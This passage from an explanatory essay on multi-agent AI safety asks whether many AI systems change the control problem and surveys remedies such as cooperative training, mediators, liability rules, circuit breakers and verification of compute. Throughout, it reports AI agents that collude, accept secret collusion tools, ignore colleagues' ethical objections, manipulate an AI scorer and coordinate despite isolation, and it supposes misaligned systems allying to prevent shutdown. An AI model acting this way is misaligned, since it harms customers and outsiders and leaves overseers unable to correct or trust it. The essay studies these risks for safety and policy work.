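The promises also include little about how much time or independent information the human must have. An officer who has five minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system might have complied with the narrower version, because it left the launch to an officer.

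## Does having many AI systems change the control problem or only add to it?

Controlling twenty AI systems is more work than controlling one, but people disagree about whether it is a different kind of work. One test is whether making each system safe on its own would also make the whole safe. If it would, having many systems only adds to the control problem. Having many changes the problem if safe systems could still form an unsafe whole, or if a remedy that works for one system is unavailable once there are several.

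If each of ten systems has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6%, nearly ten times the risk from a single system. Engineers could roughly halve that risk by halving each system's risk, without studying how the systems interact. Making each system more reliable would not have helped with the two driving models that had opposite rules about ambulances, because each rule was sound and following it more reliably would not have cleared the road.

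*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested teams in which each agent chose whether to make a query before acting, and the team succeeded only if every agent's final action was correct. In teams of ten based on the model Sol, each agent was right 96% of the time. Ten independent agents with that accuracy would all be right in 66.5% of runs (0.96<sup>10</sup>), and the real teams succeeded in 68.9%. Larger Sol teams failed more often simply because they had more members that could fail. But agents based on the model Muse Spark 1.1 changed their behaviour as the group grew. They made the query 48% of the time in pairs and only 18% of the time in groups of ten.

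The test works only if "safe" has a fixed meaning. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that "misalignment" can become an explanation for every failure if people infer it from the harm. Nobody could then find an aligned system that did harm, because the harm would count as proof of misalignment. It is better to set the standard in advance and judge a system by what it tries to do, whatever the outcome.

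### Does alignment carry over from the parts to the whole?

Suppose two companies send AI agents to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, with the same payoffs as before, and each agent is perfectly aligned with its own company. Both agents still defect, and each company gets 1 when it could have had 3. Better alignment can't improve this result, because both agents are already perfectly aligned.

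The companies' interests conflict quite sharply in this game, but Hammond and colleagues point out that aligned agents can produce disastrous outcomes even if their objectives are almost the same. An example is the traveller's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994. An airline has lost two identical antiques and asks each owner separately to name a value between $2 and $100. It pays both owners the lower figure, plus $2 for the one who named it and minus $2 for the other. If both say $100, each gets $100. But an agent acting for one owner could say $99 and get $101. The other agent can foresee this and say $98, and the same reasoning continues until both say $2, which is the only equilibrium.

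The two payments never differ by more than $4, so the owners want nearly the same thing. Yet perfectly loyal agents that reason this way cost each owner $98. If the upper limit were $1 million, the same reasoning would cost each owner almost $1 million. People who play the game usually name much higher figures and do better. AI agents might too, but alignment alone doesn't guarantee it.

People who think that many systems only add to the control problem can accept both examples. They can point out that nobody has lost control of an AI system, since each principal could still redirect its agent or switch it off. They see the problem that remains after alignment as ordinary human rivalry, which aligned agents would help to settle. A company prefers the 3 from mutual restraint to the 1 from mutual defection, so a capable and loyal agent would explain the trap and suggest a way out, such as a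 contract that fines any defector 2.5. The fine would reduce the payoff from defecting from 5 to 2.5 if the other side held back, and from 1 to −1.5 if the other side defected. Restraint brings 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it would be the better choice in both.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard similarly hoped that AI systems serving different people might work out that they had to cooperate to protect those people. But he still called the choice between one superintelligent system and several a dilemma, because the interactions among several would be very hard to predict, while a single one would have absolute power over humanity.

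A contract with fines needs somebody to collect them, and rival states have no court that can do so. Because an aligned adviser is loyal to only one side, it also has a reason to help its government bluff about a secret weapon if the bluff would get a better deal. Two aligned advisers would therefore face the same problems of private information and commitment that can make bargaining fail between rational states, though they might find solutions that human diplomats would miss.

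Those who think that having many systems changes the problem also dispute the claim that nobody has lost control, because people can control each AI system without controlling what the systems do together. In Andrew Critch's story of the production web, each board could in principle correct its own company's AI, but no board could slow the whole web by itself.

AI agents may satisfy their principals and still harm outsiders, as when sellers' agents keep prices high for customers. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic alignment drift" for agents that each look aligned in isolation but come to collude through repeated interaction. Each seller's agent serves its principal well, so an auditor who checks for that will find nothing wrong.

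The evidence from experiments with real models is mixed. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests of Anthropic's artificial consultancy and software team. The researchers based the consultancy's tasks on cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In one task, the agents had to suggest how a regional bank could increase its profits. The researchers scored the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, using Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

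With Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy scored 0.48 lower on average than a single agent with the same task. Single agents refused more often, but that explained only about a fifth of the difference. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, without knowing which proposals came from teams. The division of labour seems to explain much of the difference. An agent preparing only a financial forecast rarely checked whether the plan would harm anyone, whereas a single agent could see the whole plan.

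A better model, Opus 4.5, removed most of this gap in two of the three settings. The gap shrank to 0.05 in the consultancy and almost vanished in a task about deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It did not shrink at all when the agents had to build a news service and false stories attracted more readers. The OpenAI models tested showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly even on its own. Training a single agent better therefore also improved the group, but did not always reduce the gap.

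Adding well-behaved agents to a group doesn't reliably help either. In the simulations in *Alignment Backfire* (2026), increasing the share of agents with safety instructions improved the group's behaviour in eight languages and worsened it in eight others. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) reports a group that was more reliable than its members because its designers gave the members separate roles and limited what each could see. If structure alone can make a group safer or more dangerous, inspecting the members isn't enough to establish that the group is safe.

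Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites on this point began with perfectly aligned agents. Someone who holds the opposite view can therefore attribute the results to faults in the individual agents, and no experiment can rule that out until someone builds agents without faults. The prisoner's dilemma avoids this objection because it assumes perfect agents from the start.

### Can anyone still switch a system off?

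The owner of a lone AI system that starts to behave strangely can switch it off and lose little except time. An owner with a rival in the market may lose far more by doing so. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability *q* that its system is dangerously misaligned, and that leaving a misaligned system running would mean a loss of 100. If switching the system off for repairs means a loss of 2, the company should do so when *q* is above 2%. If its customers would leave for a rival and never come back, the loss might be 30, and the company would keep the system running until *q* was above 30%. If the rival's system might well cause the same disaster, so that switching off removes only half of the danger, the threshold rises to 60%.

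The off switch works in all these cases, but competition gives the owner a reason not to use it. The problem is worse in war, because an army that relied on AI for air defence could hardly switch it off during a missile attack, even if the system had begun to make odd decisions.

This too may look like an ordinary human problem with a familiar solution, which is to make all the rivals stop together. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, so an airline that stopped flying it no longer had to worry about losing passengers to rivals that kept flying theirs. Experts seem to think that this kind of pressure is manageable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel of 272 specialists rated competitive dynamics, the pressure to release unsafe systems in a race, as one of the two most severe of 24 risks. They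 put the chance of it causing a catastrophe within five years at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as usual. If companies and governments took pragmatic measures, the panel still put five risks above 10%, but competitive dynamics was not among them.

The solution depends on an authority that can stop every rival, and no authority has that power over both the United States and China. Each government could stop its own companies, but it would have to trust the other to do the same. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed that a company will sometimes accept weeks or months of delay for safety, but neither had to switch off a system on which most of its income, or its country's defence, depended.

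Groups can also be hard to stop for technical reasons. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who found that individually corrigible agents can be collectively incorrigible. For example, suppose ten agents share a job and each stops as soon as its operator tells it to, but the others treat a stopped agent as if it had crashed and start a replacement. Even though every agent obeys, an operator who shuts them down one by one will never finish.

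A company could deal with this by giving all its agents a single command to stop. If the ten agents belonged to ten companies in different countries, nobody could give that command.

Switching systems off can also do damage when many owners do it at once. In the 2010 flash crash, many automated trading systems shut down as a precaution, which together left some shares with almost no buyers at reasonable prices. Hospitals or power companies whose AI systems relied on one another might face a similar problem, because stopping one system for safety would remove something the others needed to work safely.

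### Do tests in isolation predict behaviour in a group?

Developers have mostly tested AI systems one at a time. For some abilities this may be good enough. Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They found 266, while separate agents that could not communicate found 21. The difference is smaller than it looks because the group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, they found flaws at similar rates per amount of text. However, the separate agents found only 12 of the group's 266 flaws, so their results would have been a reasonable guide to how fast the group would find flaws, but not to which ones it would find.

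Decisions can depend on details that a test of one agent leaves out. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), Bajaj, Singh and colleagues changed only the order in which the same agents took turns. For Llama 3B, a small model, the share of cases the group approved varied by 59 percentage points depending on the order. The effect also appeared in larger models.

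Conformity is another reason why groups can behave unexpectedly. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of identical agents that each held one of two opinions. They picked one agent at a time, told it what all the others thought and asked for its own view. Let *m* be the lead of the first opinion, which runs from −1 if everyone holds the second to 1 if everyone holds the first. In nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent chose the first opinion nearly always fitted the formula

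*P* = ½ × {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, *β* measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures their own preference for the first opinion.

For example, when *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the others hold the second opinion, it chooses the first only about 6% of the time. A large group that starts with this 90% majority gets stuck, with more than 95% of its members holding the second opinion, which the group would have rejected if it had started evenly divided. At this level of conformity, the group can escape only if *h* is above about 0.27.

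According to the formula, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and about 30% could trap ChatGPT. For one pair about sex and gender, the researchers temporarily added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 Gemma agents. The group switched sides and stayed there after the researchers removed the 35. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma groups returned to renewable energy from every starting point. In these experiments, "misaligned" describes any group that ends up against its own usual preference, so a trapped group is not necessarily dangerous.

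In the study, *β* and *h* describe how one agent responds to a given majority, and they predicted well which groups would get stuck. A tester may therefore be able to learn a lot about a group from a single agent, provided that the agent faces a realistic crowd.

A developer can create a crowd of agents from copies of its own model, but in use the model may meet agents that belong to rivals. Hammond and colleagues note that developers might have to test their agents together, which commercial secrecy could prevent. The number of combinations is also a problem. Ten models can form 252 groups of five, and each group can take turns in 120 orders, which makes 30,240 arrangements for a single task.

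According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated in July 2026, although they were meant to be isolated from each other. This matters mainly for testing, because a test in isolation can be misleading if the isolation fails.

### Will AI systems check one another or ally against humans?

Some writers think that several AI systems would be easier to control than one, because they could keep each other in check. Drexler (2019) notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence have usually pictured it as a single rational mind with goals of its own, and instead describes general intelligence as a collection of AI services. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that these services need not conspire, because collusion becomes harder as the parties' knowledge, abilities and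 roles become more different and more opposed, and often as the number of parties grows. The people who set up AI systems can arrange these conditions, for example by making some systems auditors and others competitors.

Using several AI auditors can make humans much more likely to learn of a harmful plan, because they need only one auditor to report it. Suppose ten auditors examine a plan, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 2.8%.

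*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), applies a similar idea to rival superintelligent systems that have different goals and cannot destroy or control one another. One system might stop another from exterminating humans because it expected its rival to gain more from the extermination than it would. If the systems wanted to help people, they and the humans could agree in advance to limit each system's power and punish any that broke the rules. That would also protect people from a well-meaning system that misunderstood what they wanted. Wu accepts that humans could still die out if power is divided, but thinks this much less likely than if one system dominates.

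The auditors in the calculation are effective only because they are independent. Suppose they share a flaw that silences all of them in 20% of cases, while each still has a 70% chance of staying silent overall. The chance that nobody reports the plan then rises from 2.8% to 21%, and adding more auditors cannot bring it below 20%.

Copies of the same model are likely to share flaws. When Anthropic told each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anderson worries that something in a shared environment, such as a company's code, might make every agent that reads it misbehave at the same time, even if none of them was hiding a goal or waiting for a signal. Models from different developers should be less alike,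 but only a few companies make the best ones.

Having different agents doesn't guarantee that any of them will object, or that the others will listen. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, some agents raised ethical objections, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent wrote a script that favoured false news and asked another to approve it. The second agent had developed a more balanced method itself, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict.

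An AI system may also deceive the one that checks it. Hammond and colleagues trained a small model on documents mentioning that language models can be manipulated, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it believed the scorer was another model, and never when it believed the scorer was human. The model, Llama 2, was an early one, and the researchers had given it the idea, so the 4% figure is weak evidence about current systems. Newer models seem harder to fool. In an Anthropic test, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

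Even systems with different flaws may have a common interest in preventing humans from switching them off. Suppose one misaligned system is trying to build as many factories as possible and another is trying to prove as many theorems as possible. They disagree about how to use the world's resources, but humans could switch off either of them. They might cooperate to remove that threat and divide the resources between themselves. If they could read each other's code, they might find it easier to trust each other than to trust people.

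In Wu's picture, humans benefit because the rivals are busy with each other. Humans would also be useful allies, but only while the rivals were so closely matched that human help could decide the outcome. Suppose two AI systems have strengths of 48 and 47, humans have 5, and the side with the greater total wins. Whichever system humans join wins, so each has a reason to offer them good terms. If both systems become ten times as strong and humans don't, the strengths are 480, 470 and 5. The stronger system then wins whichever side humans join, so neither needs to offer them anything.

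Commercial pressure may also make AI systems better at forming alliances. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* expects more systems in which several agents share the work, because this speeds up long tasks. The agents must exchange information and avoid getting in each other's way, so developers have a reason to train them to coordinate. An agent that learned to do this well might also be better at working with other agents against its supervisors. Drexler's auditors need a different skill, finding each other's faults, which may earn a developer less money.

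### A judgement on each question

Having many AI systems changes the control problem because alignment does not automatically carry over from individual agents to groups, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. How much this matters in practice is less certain. The improvement from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 suggests that many of the ethical failures in today's AI teams come from weaknesses in individual models, which developers can reduce. Rivalry between principals will remain, though aligned advisers would probably reduce the damage it causes.

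Whether people can still switch a system off depends on who the rivals are. If they are companies under one government, having many systems mostly adds to the control problem, because a regulator can order all of them to stop. Rivalry between states changes the problem, because switching off a dangerous system is the simplest remedy, but neither state may dare to do it alone. This is probably the most serious of the four changes, since a state that won't switch off a system may not be able to correct it either.

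Testing AI agents in isolation measures some abilities fairly well but is a poor guide to how the agents will behave together. This changes the control problem, but in a more limited way, because realistic tests with other agents could reveal much of what isolated tests miss. Developers can already run such tests with copies of their own models, but they can't easily include a rival company's private systems, and a hostile army's would be even harder to include.

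Having many AI systems could make control easier only if the systems check one another. This is most likely to work when the systems differ, when a single report is enough to stop a plan, and when humans can still act on that report. Misaligned superintelligent systems might meet none of these conditions, in which case having many of them would offer little protection. The evidence is weakest for such systems, because no experiment has tested whether systems that powerful would side with humans or with each other.

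## What could make interactions among AI systems safer?

Developers can train AI agents to cooperate, and companies and governments can change the rules under which agents interact. Most of these measures are still proposals or have worked only in small games, and nearly all of them could also do harm.

### Training agents to cooperate

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour has earned a reward. If two agents learn this way by playing each other, each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings and learns that taking more earns a higher reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods, and all the models became greedy.

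The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which also takes the partner's results into account. It scores each move roughly as

own gain + β × own recent gains × partner's gain

Gains are relative to what the agent expected, and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose β is 0.5, and a generous move lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 4. If the agent's recent gains add up to 2, the move scores −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 3, and training makes such moves more likely. If they add up to −2, the move scores −5, and training makes it less likely, so the agent learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

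In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round, close to full cooperation, while agents trained without the extra term averaged 1.0. In a game where players divide hats, books and balls, they reached about 86% of the best possible total, compared with about 65% for greedy pairs. In the third game, players exchange messages before they divide coins. The table shows average payoffs per round.

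| Pair | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Always cooperative, both | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Always cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, both | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents that always cooperate do best among themselves but lose badly to a greedy opponent. Advantage Alignment agents give up some of the gains from cooperation to protect themselves against such opponents. This protection also worked against an opponent that was still learning. A small model trained to beat GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, learned to lie about the rules, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock. The same kind of learner ended up cooperating when it played against an Advantage Alignment agent.

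The method is still unreliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy behavior, and all three runs with a model from another family broke down into malformed output. The successful models were small, and the games had only two players.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate by varying their partners. The agents were small models without language skills. They played half their games against another learner and half against opponents with random fixed strategies, without being told which they faced. To do well, an agent had to work out its opponent's strategy and adapt to it. But an opponent can exploit an adaptable agent by making an unfair bargain its best option. When two agents that had learned this kind of extortion met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only against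 other learners, or that knew whom they were facing, defected. Because the cooperation came from mutual pressure, the agents may still extort a weaker partner.

Studies have reached different conclusions about how cooperative today's language models are without such training. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing partners, while Google's Gemma cooperated 93% and 88% of the time. But *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models consistently defected in dilemmas played only once. How much of a game's history a model can see may also affect how much it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% when it could see one past round to 25% when it could see 80, although several other models always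 cooperated.

A high rate of cooperation isn't necessarily a good sign, because an agent that cooperates regardless of the payoffs is easy to exploit. *Coopshift* (2026) describes a stage of training that raised cooperation by 6 to 15 percentage points across five games. With a memory of 40 rounds, however, the effect of payoffs on cooperation shrank from 12.6 points to 0.75.

### Why the same skills help collusion

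An agent that cooperates well can predict its partner, keep to an unspoken bargain, and notice and punish cheating. Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs kept prices high in much the same way. Suppose two sellers earn 1 each when they compete and 3 each when they keep prices high, and high prices cost their customers 6. The sellers together gain 4 from high prices, which is less than their customers lose, but training that counts only the sellers' payoffs will still reward high prices.

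Developers could subtract customers' losses from an AI system's reward, if they can foresee who will bear those losses. They can't easily teach a system to steer other learners without also teaching it harmful uses of that skill. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models could steer a learning partner towards an outcome that benefited both, or towards one that benefited only themselves.

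### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to give selfish agents a reason to cooperate. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeating the game worked far less well when partners changed, because a cheated agent might never again meet the one that cheated it.

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who asks it to. Suppose a mediator in the prisoner's dilemma from the opening section announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and 1 by defecting independently. If B plays independently, A does as well by delegating as by defecting. So A never does worse by delegating than by playing independently, and the same is true for B.

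When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful agents became more common, these arrangements produced even more cooperation. This is encouraging because competition usually reduces cooperation in such games. But competitors can also use a mediator to form a cartel. For example, landlords who all let the same service set their rents are using it as a mediator, and their tenants have no say in the rents it sets.

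### Identity, records and liability

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a much larger set of rules in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that hand tasks to each other, and that people might not notice right away. They would have agents trade in markets with controlled connections to the outside world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) calls such a market a sandbox economy and points out that it can't be useful if it is completely sealed.

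Every agent in the market would have a hard-to-forge identity linked to a legal owner. Agents created by other agents would need one too, or an owner could avoid responsibility by having its agent create a helper. A tamper-proof log would record important decisions, so investigators could trace a harmful result through a chain of agents to whoever authorised it.

Without such identities, a bad reputation has little effect, because the owner can delete an agent and restart it under another name. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore make agents deposit a bond before taking on risky work. If cheating gains an agent 100 and has a 20% chance of being detected, the bond must be at least 500 to deter it. Small honest firms might not be able to afford such a deposit. The logs would contain trade secrets and personal information, which would attract thieves and governments that want to watch people.

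Liability could make owners more careful, but several owners may have contributed to the same harm. Suppose agents belonging to three firms together cause a loss of 900, and any one of the firms could have prevented it for 400. If each firm must pay a third, none will spend 400 to avoid paying 300. If the law makes one of them pay the full 900, that firm has good reason to spend the 400. Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which holds a firm responsible for what its employees do together. They would also require insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents.

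Who can enforce such rules depends on where agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation runs, shared environments with agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. It lists identity standards among the missing infrastructure.

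### Limits on what agents may promise

An agent that can sign contracts or make threats can also commit its owner to something disastrous. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes limiting an agent's economic powers according to how well it withstands attempts to mislead it. The agent's worst result would set the limit, so an agent that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on three tests would have only the powers that go with 0.3. Random retests would catch agents that had become less reliable. The proposal is a design with mathematical proofs, and its guarantees depend on the quality of the tests.

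Regulators could also require an expiry date or human approval for large commitments. This would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would weaken useful promises as well as threats, because a rival has less reason to trust a promise of restraint that a human can cancel.

### Do enforced rules work on AI agents?

Pierucci and colleagues tested their "institutional" approach, which relies on outside monitoring and penalties instead of trusting agents to follow instructions. Two AI-run firms repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs.

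| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban in the agents' instructions | 44.4% |
| Monitoring with warnings, fines and suspension | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more under it than without it. Under the enforced rules, a simple program checked for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and could suspend it as a last step. The program imposed 427 fines in the 90 runs, so it often punished firms after they had misbehaved.

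The result is promising but probably overstates how well the method works. The program penalised concentration and specialisation, which the researchers also used to measure collusion. If firms had learned to fix prices without dividing the products between them, neither measure might have shown it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds, and they tested only two firms at a time.

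Competition authorities have another tool that might work on AI agents. Many don't punish the first cartel member to confess, which makes it risky for members to trust each other. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines how to adapt such methods. But rewarding confessions could lead an agent to report a cartel that doesn't exist, so investigators would need independent evidence.

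### Circuit breakers for agents

A five-second trading pause helped end the fall in E-mini prices during the 2010 flash crash. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for markets of AI agents. A sudden jump in transactions, or a group of agents hoarding computing power, might trigger one. The response would start with higher fees or a speed limit for the agents involved, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity until someone found the cause.

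Trading halts may also encourage the selling they are meant to limit. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before they lost the chance, and regulators suspended the rule after four days. AI agents could react to an approaching limit much faster.

Agents might also learn to stay just below a known limit. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping some triggers secret, although secrecy would make it harder for honest firms to avoid a shutdown. Whoever controlled the breaker could abuse it to stop competitors. If safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, customers may choose agents with fewer checks, unless certified agents can charge more or regulators keep uncertified ones out of the market.

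### Testing agents in groups

A group test measures what happens to everyone involved, such as how much the agents earn together, whether they exploit a weak partner, and how they affect outsiders. Tewolde and colleagues had their six models play in every possible combination, because a model that cooperates with its own copies may not cooperate with others.

Other tests measure agents' willingness to cheat. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents accepted secret tools for colluding even though they acknowledged that the tools were unfair. The wording of the offer affected how often they accepted. A developer that tests only clearly labelled offers could therefore overestimate how safe its agents are.

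Such tests are still rare. In April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two benchmarks that concerned systems of several agents among the hundreds they checked on popular leaderboards. One was Vending-Bench, the business simulation from Andon Labs. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed testing several agents together as a gap in the available evaluation methods. By late 2026 Anthropic had published experiments on groups of its own agents, but Anderson's review suggests that group tests were not a routine part of releasing a model.

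Tests of single agents don't yet provide a firm base for this work. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 safety benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. Agreement between the four benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which could easily be chance. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered different dangers, but a developer could make almost any model look good by choosing the right benchmark.

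Rare failures also take many test runs to find. A developer would need about 300 independent runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%, and each run might involve dozens of agents. Developers may also train their models until they pass a known test, which makes the test less informative.

### What rivals could verify

A limit on AI development is more likely to last if each side can check that the other is obeying it. Roussel and colleagues note that a lack of ways to verify compliance could prevent two states from pausing even when a pause would serve both their interests. Nuclear inspectors could use physical measurements to check compliance, but no comparable instrument can show that an AI system is harmless. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from outside. Inspectors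 told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

Computing equipment is easier to check, because advanced chips come from very few factories and large data centres use a lot of electricity.

| | What outsiders could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and approximate location | Smuggled chips or secret stockpiles |
| Data centres | Buildings, power supply and cooling | What the chips are computing |
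| Training runs | Amount of computing, if the chips keep records | Better algorithms, or many small runs |
| Finished models | Behaviour in tests | Hidden copies, or behaviour in new situations |

A chip could help prove its location by answering messages from a trusted server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This works only if the chip has a secret key that its owner can't move to another machine.

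Limiting the amount of computing is useful because small operators can't easily exceed a high cap. A training run that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 29 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, but almost eight years on 1,000 of them. However, if better algorithms cut the computing needed to a third each year, then after three years 1,000 chips could achieve the same result in three and a half months. A fixed cap would therefore weaken over time, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

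In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check training runs without developers handing over their models. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would choose some chips and check that the fingerprints matched the record. If 5% of the registered chips were working on a secret project, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Sampling would not detect unregistered chips, so the proposal also requires inspectors to track chips from the factory.

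In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement that goes further. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban some kinds of AI research. The research ban would be the hardest part to verify, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

Inspection also has dangers. Inspectors could steal technology, and a register of data centres would help a state plan sabotage. A state that passed every inspection might gain its rivals' trust while working on something the agreement didn't cover.

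### Hotlines and shared reports of incidents

States that can't yet agree on limits can still exchange information. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control. They recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons.

The best-known measure of this kind is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963 after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. A similar line for AI incidents could let a government explain that its system had acted by mistake. Letting AI players exchange messages made war less common in Chupilkin's simulated crises. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

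AI developers can also learn from each other's accidents. Airline crews in the United States have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the aviation regulator usually doesn't punish those who promptly report an unintentional violation. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

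Such reports could help a developer recognise a failure that began with another company's agents. Attackers could also learn from them how to cause such failures, so Tomašev and colleagues would give access only to vetted overseers and their monitoring systems. Companies may not report failures if doing so is likely to get them sued, but complete immunity from lawsuits would remove a reason to be careful.

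A report or a telephone call may also come too late. If two military systems respond to each other every ten seconds, they can take 30 steps in the five minutes officials need to arrange a call. States could agree in advance that both sides' automated systems will briefly hold fire whenever either side opens the hotline. An attacker could use the pause to gain time, so each side would probably insist on keeping its missile defences running.
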